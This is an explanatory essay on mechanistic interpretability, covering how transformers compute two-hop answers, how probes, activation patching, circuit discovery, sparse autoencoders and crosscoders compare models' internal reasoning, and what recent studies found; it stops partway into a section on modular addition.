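# How architecture, training data and post-training shape internal reasoning in language models

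## What is internal reasoning, and what could shape it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces activations, vectors of numbers that the user never sees. Internal reasoning is the computation in those activations that leads from the input to an answer. The text a model writes, including any step-by-step working, is a product of that computation and may be a poor account of it.

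Two models can reach the same answer in different ways. One may work through an intermediate fact while the other has memorised the result, and their answers will match until they face a question the memorised result doesn't cover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore separates behavioural study, which treats a model as a black box and records its inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the activations and weights behind those outputs. Developers influence the weights through the network's design, the text they train it on and the training they give it afterwards.

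### One question through a transformer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". The answer depends on two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Texas the bridge entity.

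The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. This vector begins the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. At first it encodes little more than which token it belongs to. Every layer then makes two additions. If h₄ stands for the vectors after layer 4, layer 5 computes:

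h′ = h₄ + Attn₅(h₄)

h₅ = h′ + MLP₅(h′)

Attn is the layer's attention part, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is its feed-forward part. The equations leave out a step that rescales the vectors. Layers only add to the vector, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore examine what each component contributed.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of its query with each available token's key, divides by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key vector, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values and adds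 the result to the residual stream. Information about "Dallas" can therefore reach the final "is", where the model must produce the answer.

The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the vector h into a much longer one, σ applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and W₂ shrinks the result back to the original size. b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing and combining information, and feed-forward layers as often retrieving facts. This division is rough, but it suggests, as a first guess, that the model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" in its feed-forward layers.

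After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Austin" gets the highest probability. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write more, the model appends the new token to the text and runs another pass.

### Features, circuits and mechanisms

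A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that tracks something a person can name, such as Texas. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the behaviour associated with the concept. They warn that finding one such direction doesn't rule out others. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse requests when a researcher adds it may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

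A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Its nodes can be attention heads, feed-forward layers or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. A mechanism is the procedure a circuit carries out. "Find the state, then find its capital" is a mechanism, and the particular features and layers that implement it in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a circuit. Another model could implement the same mechanism with a different circuit.

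Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of this two-step mechanism. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That last result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. The researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so a model may use more than one mechanism to answer a single question.

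The researchers traced the steps in a more readable replacement model that only approximates the original, and confirmed them with interventions on the original. Their tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample of successes. The Dallas result shows that a production model can do two-step reasoning inside a forward pass, but not how often it does.

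### What changes when the model writes its steps down

A forward pass goes through the layers once, in order. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, explain how this can limit a model's ability to answer two-hop questions. Suppose a model stores "Dallas is in Texas" in layer 20 and "the capital of Texas is Austin" in layer 10. By the time Texas appears in the activations, the pass is already past layer 10, where the model could have used it to retrieve the capital.

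The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. If it first writes "Dallas is in Texas", the token "Texas" becomes part of the input, and the next pass can use it from the first layer. Attention also lets later tokens use the activations of earlier ones, but that information only moves up through the layers, so the model has to write a token to return a result to the first layer.

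Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts of the form "the spouse of A is B" and "B was born in city C", and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was the spouse of A born?", with its answer. They tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs. All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps, but scored at chance when they couldn't.

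Models can sometimes combine facts silently. The same models often succeeded when one of the two facts came from their original training, or when both facts had appeared in the same document. The order of storage doesn't fully explain the failures either, since Llama 3 still failed when the researchers forced it to learn the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones.

While a model writes, it can also do internal computation unrelated to the words it is producing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while evaluating 3² − 2. The researchers used a tool that estimates which words an activation disposes the model to produce. Partway through the word "crookedly", the tool gave "nine" in the middle layers, "seven" in later ones, and the rest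 of "crookedly" in the last layers. None of the arithmetic appeared in the copied sentence. It is a separate and harder question whether written steps match internal ones when a model is supposed to be showing its work.

### How two models can differ inside

Models can differ in what they represent, and so can a single model at different stages of training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. During training, they repeatedly replaced its activations for a bridge entity with activations for the same entity from a different fact. Early on, the swap usually made the answer wrong, which suggests that the model represented the same entity differently for each fact. Later the swap did little harm, and over the same period the model began to answer two-hop questions it hadn't seen.

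Models can also differ in the procedure they run. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can find the year and then the host, or it can say "United States" because that name often appeared near hers in training or because it is a common answer. To test for the two-step procedure, Yang and colleagues had to exclude questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in the training text.

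Finally, two models can contain the same procedure but use it at different times. One model might be able to correct an error but seldom do so, while another does it whenever a calculation goes wrong. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report the argument that the original model already has the basic reasoning abilities, and that this extra training teaches it when to use them. Researchers still dispute how far that holds.

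Higher accuracy is compatible with any of these differences, so telling them apart requires tools that work on activations, such as probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders.

### The choices, in the order they act

Architecture is the fixed design of the network: how many layers it has, how wide the vectors are, how attention works, and whether layers repeat. It varies even among transformers. In Llama 3, groups of attention heads share their keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 compresses keys and values instead, and it sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, a design called mixture of experts. Architecture limits which facts and procedures a model can learn in training, for instance by setting how many sequential steps fit into one pass, but it doesn't contain any itself.

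Pretraining then sets the weights. The model predicts the next token over a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Towards the end, many developers switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text with more mathematics, code and worked solutions, a phase often called mid-training. The resulting model is called a base model.

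Everything after that is post-training, which comes in several forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. When another, usually stronger, model wrote the examples, this is distillation.
- Preference training starts from comparisons between responses, by people or by another model, and makes the preferred kind more likely.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model make its own attempts at a problem and rewards those whose answer passes an automatic check.

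Hu and colleagues trace the usual way of training reasoning models, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, to DeepSeek-R1. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages. Adding a round of SFT first fixed these problems.

Each training stage starts from the weights the previous one left, so the same step can affect two models differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that a problem may be useful to a base model that sometimes solves it but not to one that always or never does, because RLVR needs a mix of good and bad attempts to learn from. We therefore can't fully describe what RLVR does to internal reasoning without specifying the base model.

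### Why a difference rarely points to its cause

Suppose a researcher finds that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use different circuits for the Dallas question. The two models differ in attention and feed-forward design. They also come from different companies, which used different pretraining text and post-training. The comparison is confounded because these possible causes vary together, so the researcher can't tell which one, or which combination, is responsible.

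Published training recipes are of limited help in identifying what improves a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues note that SFT on long chains of thought, distillation and RLVR recur in the reports on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning and others. But developers who report the same methods may have used different problems, sources of example solutions and answer checkers, so a gain that seems to come from the training algorithm may come from the data.

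There are two ways to separate the effects of architecture, training data and post-training. One is to compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of a single model from different points in its training. A base model and its post-trained version share an architecture and a pretraining history, so any differences between them arose in post-training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this comparison. In the post-trained model, but not in its base model, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the activations while the model was still processing the user's message. Post-training caused this difference, but identifying which part of post-training was responsible would require checkpoints from between its stages.

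The other way is to train models that differ in only one respect. Zhang and colleagues did this with their small transformer, which had eight layers. They taught it each individual fact, but built its two-hop training questions from only some of them. It learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had already served as a second step in training. Otherwise it stayed near chance, even though it had learned both facts. The researchers then kept the task but changed the architecture so that the top four layers used the same weights as the bottom four. In effect, the model ran one set of layers twice. This version succeeded on all the test questions. It had fewer separate weights than the original, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement.

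Changing the training procedure or the data can also help, without a change of architecture. Zhang and colleagues also got a large improvement by keeping the original design and giving the upper layers extra training on the missing facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports fixing a similar failure by changing only the data, adding trivial examples in which the model is given the bridge entity and must return it unchanged. So a released model that combines facts well could owe this to its layers, its training procedure or its data, and we can't tell which from the ability alone.

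Few matched runs use large models, because training a frontier model a second time to vary one ingredient costs more than almost anyone will pay. The cleanest evidence about causes therefore tends to come from small models on artificial tasks. Most comparisons of the large models people use involve several changes at once.

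## How can the internal reasoning of two models be compared?

Suppose two models complete the Dallas prompt with "Austin". To find out whether they reached that answer the same way, a researcher needs to know what information each model holds in its activations, whether the model uses that information, and which components pass it along. No single method shows all three. Most methods work on one model at a time, so the researcher applies the same method to both and compares the results.

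### Reading information with probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents the state while it answers questions like the Dallas one, a researcher collects prompts about many cities, runs the model on each, and saves the activation vector h at one layer and one token. The researcher then labels each vector with the correct state, trains the probe on most of the vectors and tests it on the rest. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the city is in Texas, the usual probe computes:

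p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Training a probe at each layer shows where the information becomes readable. The two models' vectors can have different lengths, because each model gets its own probe.

According to Barez and colleagues, this work peaked between 2016 and 2019, when researchers read syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence lengths from activations. They also warn that finding information in activations supports fewer conclusions than it seems to. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but the model itself may never do so.

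A probe may succeed by supplying information that the activation lacks. If the activation encodes only "Dallas", a probe trained to predict the state can still learn from its labels that Dallas is in Texas. Success on cities left out of the probe's training data makes this explanation less likely, and so does using a simple probe.

A second reason is that later layers may not use what the probe finds. They respond to the activation only through their own weights, which may not pick up the direction w. A model that has memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" could still have activations in which a probe detects Texas, because Dallas and Texas often occur together in text. Its probe results would look like those of a model that identifies the state and uses it to find the capital.

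Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, encountered this problem while using another method of reading activations. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found directions that clearly tracked text about the Falun Gong, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found directions that clearly tracked text about conflicts with Native Americans. Pushing the activations along these directions had no consistent effect on what the models wrote. The researchers suspect that the directions only accompany broader features that do affect the output.

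A failed probe is weak evidence too, since the model may encode the information in a form that a simple classifier can't decode. Probes can therefore suggest where two models differ, but a researcher has to change the activations to find out whether the difference matters.

### Testing use: patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Dallas prompt and the same prompt with Oakland instead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these the clean and the corrupted input. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations, then runs the clean prompt again with one component's output replaced by its output from the corrupted run, and measures how far the score for "Austin" falls relative to "Sacramento". A large fall means that the component carried information about the city or the state,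 and that the model used it.

Patching only detects what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so swapping activations between them can't reveal the components that recognise that request. Patching can also miss a component that has a backup elsewhere in the network.

Testing components this way also takes a lot of compute, because each one needs its own run. Researchers therefore often use an approximation called attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all components at once. They multiply the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly. One version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

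Ablation removes a component instead of swapping its contents. The researcher sets its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare each loss with the loss from removing a random set of components of the same number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / accuracy of the intact model

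If a model scores 80% intact, 70% with the random set removed and 30% with the chosen set removed, the necessity of the chosen set is (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.80, or 0.5. Without the random control, the researcher would attribute all 50 points of lost accuracy to the chosen components, even though 10 of those points come from the general damage of removing any components.

Steering changes a model's activations from h to h + αv while it runs, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies whatever v represents and a negative α suppresses it. One way to find v is to average the activations on prompts that show a behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that don't. If the output changes as expected for both signs of α, v can control the behaviour. This doesn't show that the model normally uses v to control it, because a large α can produce activations that no ordinary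 prompt would.

These tests measure different things, so a feature can pass one and fail another. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the associated behaviour, and whether the effect is limited to that concept.

A researcher can compare two models by running the same intervention in each. If replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California changes the answer in only one model, the two are probably using different mechanisms, provided the researcher has found the right place to intervene in both. Copying activations directly from one model into another makes sense for a base model and its post-trained version, whose vectors have the same layout, but not for Llama and Qwen, whose layouts are unrelated. Researchers can also intervene on the written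 steps of a chain of thought, which tests the role of the text rather than the activations behind it.

### Circuit discovery

Patching gives a list of components that matter. Circuit discovery adds the connections between them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual workflow:

1. Choose a task and write a dataset of prompts with correct answers.
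2. Treat the whole model as a graph of nodes and edges.
3. Score every edge on every prompt, by patching or an approximation to it.
4. Average the scores over the dataset and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces most of the model's behaviour, usually at least 80%.

They measure that last condition with a faithfulness score:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

The margin m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with nothing intact. If the margin is 4 for G, −1 for ∅ and 3 for C, faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

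A researcher can compare the circuits of a base model and its post-trained version by counting the edges they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. Llama and Qwen have no corresponding edges to count, so the researcher has to work out what procedure each model's circuit carries out and compare the procedures.

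Both comparisons assume that each model has one circuit for the task. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption by mixing equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what a particular box contains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks relied on different mechanisms. The workflow still returned a single circuit for the mixture, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. These scores matched or exceeded those of the separate circuits on their own tasks. Nearly all of the single circuit's edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A high faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that a circuit implements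 only one mechanism.

The same thing may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter but not what the model had to do. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, where the model could do the task. For 136 pairs of variants, they tested whether one variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other about as well as the other's own circuit did. It did in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

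The 86 one-way failures are ambiguous. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also covered adding two, but not the reverse. The longer sum may use everything the shorter one does and something more, which is hardly a different mechanism. The 7 two-way failures, about 5% of the pairs, are much better evidence of different mechanisms. They came only from entity binding and from a task in which the model must work out who received an object. On sequence completion, every pair transferred in both directions.

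Even so, a one-way failure can mislead someone comparing models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who tested one model with questions about early objects and another with questions about late ones could easily mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between models.

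Rai and colleagues propose recording which edges have high scores for each prompt, clustering prompts with similar records, and running circuit discovery on each cluster. For the 7 pairs that failed in both directions, clustering put the two variants into different clusters, and the resulting circuits divided the variants cleanly for 4 of these pairs. On the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random, so it seems to work mainly where the difference is already large.

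A circuit can also be stable across a task's prompts without being specific to that task. Li and Subramani examined six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They built a circuit for each prompt, then formed a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. When the components were attention heads and feed-forward layers, the task circuit found with EAP-IG covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating one of these circuits from another task.

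The main reason is that the circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward layers. If two models share such a circuit for addition, they may therefore share only layers that each needs for every task. Addition was the one exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

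The problem was reversed at the level of individual neurons. These circuits were specific to their task, since ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's. But the neurons that recurred across prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, so there was hardly a common circuit to describe.

The discovery method also mattered. Li and Subramani also ran relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different backward signal. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' component circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks. So a comparison between models has to use the same discovery method, the same kind of component and the same prompts for both. It should also report how much circuits differ within one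 model, so that readers can judge whether a difference between two models is large.

### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of heads, layers or neurons, researchers can compare features, which they often find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector h as a short list of active features and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = σ(E h + b)

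ĥ = D z + c

The encoder matrix E turns h into a much longer vector z, with one entry for every feature in the dictionary. The function σ keeps the entries from going negative and sets most of them to zero. The decoder matrix D then adds up the directions of the active features to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b and c are learned constants. Training minimises:

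loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on using many features, and α sets the weight of that penalty. In an L1-trained SAE, S(z) is the sum of the activations. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. To name a feature, researchers read the passages on which it is most active, or have another language model read them.

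A feature may not activate on everything its label covers. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. A researcher who used the S feature to check whether a model was tracking initial letters would get a false negative on that word.

A larger problem for comparing models is that the dictionary depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the features in each pair to maximise overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that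 point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They found that 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small research model, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features.

Even with nine sparse autoencoders (SAEs), about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had good explanations, so they weren't just noise. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs did.

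A later experiment suggests that the missing features matter less than these percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure may differ from the earlier ones for several reasons, including a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule that compared only decoder directions. Most features were either very stable or very unstable. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to track surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

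Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't arbitrary either, but each SAE divided that region differently. The paper's explanation is that SAEs recover the region but have no unique way of choosing directions inside it.

If a researcher trained one SAE on Llama and another on Qwen, many features would have no match even if the two models were identical. Pooling several runs reduces this problem, but training one dictionary on both models addresses it more directly.

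### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of two models on the same text and describes both with a single list of features. It is the main tool of model diffing, which looks for specific differences between two models. Overall similarity scores such as centered kernel alignment don't identify those differences. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with the chat model its developer made from it by post-training.

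Call the base model A and the chat model B. For each piece of text, the encoder reads both activation vectors and computes one activation fⱼ for each feature j. Each model then has its own decoder:

ĥᴬ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼᴬ + bᴬ

ĥᴮ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼᴮ + bᴮ

A feature is therefore active to the same degree for both models, but it can have a different direction and length in each. The original version trains on the two reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty:

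loss = ‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

The double bars around dⱼ stand for its length, or norm. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base decoder vector has no use and should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore label features by their relative decoder norm:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖dⱼᴮ‖ − ‖dⱼᴬ‖) / max(‖dⱼᴬ‖, ‖dⱼᴮ‖))

Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Take three invented features with two-dimensional decoder vectors, all of which have the vector (3, 4) in the chat model, with length 5:

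| Base decoder vector | Length | Calculation | Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.7, 3.6) | 4.5 | ½ (1 + 0.5/5) | 0.55 | shared |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | ½ (1 + 3/5) | 0.80 | none |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | ½ (1 + 4.5/5) | 0.95 | chat-only |

The label depends only on the lengths. A feature could point in quite different directions in the two models and still count as shared.

The same construction works with more than two models, and researchers have used it to follow features across the checkpoints of a single one.

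### How an L1 penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty in crosscoders can produce chat-only features even when the concept exists in both models, and they identified two ways this happens. Early work with crosscoders had found a distinct group of chat-only features, which suggested that post-training had created new concepts.

They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation and 1 unit to the base model's. With the feature's activation fixed at 1, the crosscoder sets a decoder length c for each model to minimise (true contribution − c)² + λc. The best c is the true contribution minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, the chat decoder has length 2 and the base decoder has length 0. Δ is then 1, which marks the feature as purely chat-only, whereas the true contributions would give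 a Δ of 0.83 and no label. The base model's share of the concept goes into the reconstruction error.

The second is Latent Decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has a decoder vector in each model, or with two features that are active together, one for each model. The L1 penalty adds up the decoder lengths, so it is the same for both options and does not favour the accurate one, the single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features with identical directions, as this would predict. A combination of other base features can also take the place of the base-only feature.

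One test for Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling finds the multiplier β that makes a supposedly chat-only feature best fit each model's activations, then divides the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. When the ratio is computed on the base model's reconstruction error instead of its full activations, a high value points to Complete Shrinkage, while a high value on the reconstruction points to Latent Decoupling.

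They replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the nk features with the largest values of fⱼ (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖) and sets the others to zero. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a useful decoder vector towards zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the nk places.

The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and of its chat version. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the ratio tests. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, and most of them passed. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, more were specific to the chat model than in the L1 set, at every threshold the researchers tried.

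They then checked whether the features affect behaviour. They added the contributions of chosen features, as given by the chat model's decoder, to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If the features capture what post-training changed, the output should move closer to the chat model's normal output. They measured the remaining distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ cut the distance by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, a high Δ made no such difference.

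The best features have recognisable subjects. Some respond to false statements by the user, others to questions about the model's own feelings, and several to different grounds for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

The crosscoders still miss much of the difference between the two models. With all its features, either kind of crosscoder cut the distance by 78% near the start of a response, but by only 59% over the whole response. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it reconstructed. The main experiments also covered only one layer of a small model.

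Because both models share the activation fⱼ, a crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old one that the chat model now uses on different occasions. We therefore can't use a list of chat-only features to settle the dispute over what post-training adds to a reasoning model.

### Comparing models with different architectures

A crosscoder can compare two models with different designs, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Until 2026, however, published crosscoder work only compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken made the first comparisons across architectures. They first had to align the models' activations by matching stretches of text, because different models split text into different tokens.

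They also had to overcome a bias opposite to the one that Minder and colleagues had found. A crosscoder has a limited number of features and has to reconstruct both models, so a feature that helps with both is more useful than one that helps with only one. As a result, it tends to miss concepts that exist in only one model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. It would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which would hide the fact that English has no word for it.

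Jiralerspong and Bricken solve this by dividing the dictionary in advance, so researchers don't have to pick a cut-off for the relative norm afterwards. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one set of features for model A, one for model B and one shared by both. It reconstructs A from A's features and the shared ones, and reconstructs B from B's features and the shared ones. A's features have a decoder vector of exactly zero in B, and B's reconstruction error does not affect their training.

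The researchers tested the dedicated crosscoder on artificial activations generated from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. However, it usually also wrongly flagged more features as exclusive to one model. Some of these were shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. The researchers accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can check them, but has no way to check a concept that the crosscoder missed.

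They applied the method to two pairs of models. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B revealed a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, narrower Qwen features for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same pair found only one of these, a version of the Communist Party feature that was less exclusive to Qwen. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B revealed a feature in the OpenAI model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text and a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek result does not independently confirm the Qwen one, because DeepSeek built its model on the Qwen3-8B base.

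The researchers verified these features by steering. Without steering, Qwen refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully, while amplifying the feature made it write propaganda. Amplifying the copyright feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics, which it mostly got wrong, so the feature controls the refusal and not the model's memory of the text. Amplifying the American exceptionalism feature made Llama assert American superiority, but the evidence for this feature is weaker because suppressing it had no notable effect.

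To check that a feature was exclusive, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used the map to transfer the feature, steered both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. The main features all received the highest score for exclusivity. The researchers call the score a proxy, and a feature can indeed fail to transfer because the map is poor. The other model can also still represent the concept behind an exclusive feature. Llama, for example, can represent the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, but has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's and works in the same way.

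These are differences in political stance and refusal rather than in how the models reason. A crosscoder trained on one layer of each model lists features without showing how one leads to another. To find out whether Llama and Qwen take different steps from Dallas to Austin, a researcher would still have to patch activations in each model. A crosscoder also doesn't show where a feature came from. Connecting the feature to particular training documents takes other tools, such as influence functions.

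Anthropic notes that one crosscoder comparison can produce thousands of features exclusive to one model, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. Jiralerspong and Bricken used automated descriptions to pick out the potentially concerning ones before testing any. The features found also vary between training runs. Across five runs that differed in the random seed or the share of features reserved for each model, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. The narrower features about China appeared in only two or three runs, so an auditor who trained the crosscoder once could easily have missed them.

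## Can two models give the same answers by different computations?

They can, and small tasks show it most clearly because a researcher can check every possible input. In modular addition, for example, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and concluded that networks with perfect accuracy had learned two different procedures. Later papers dispute whether the trained networks differed in this way. The two procedures themselves are simple enough to work through by hand.

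### Adding angles or averaging points

Both procedures start by turning each number into a point on a circle. With p numbers, the number a becomes:

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k sets the order of the numbers around the circle, and k = 1 gives the usual order. A trained network uses several circles at once, each with its own k.

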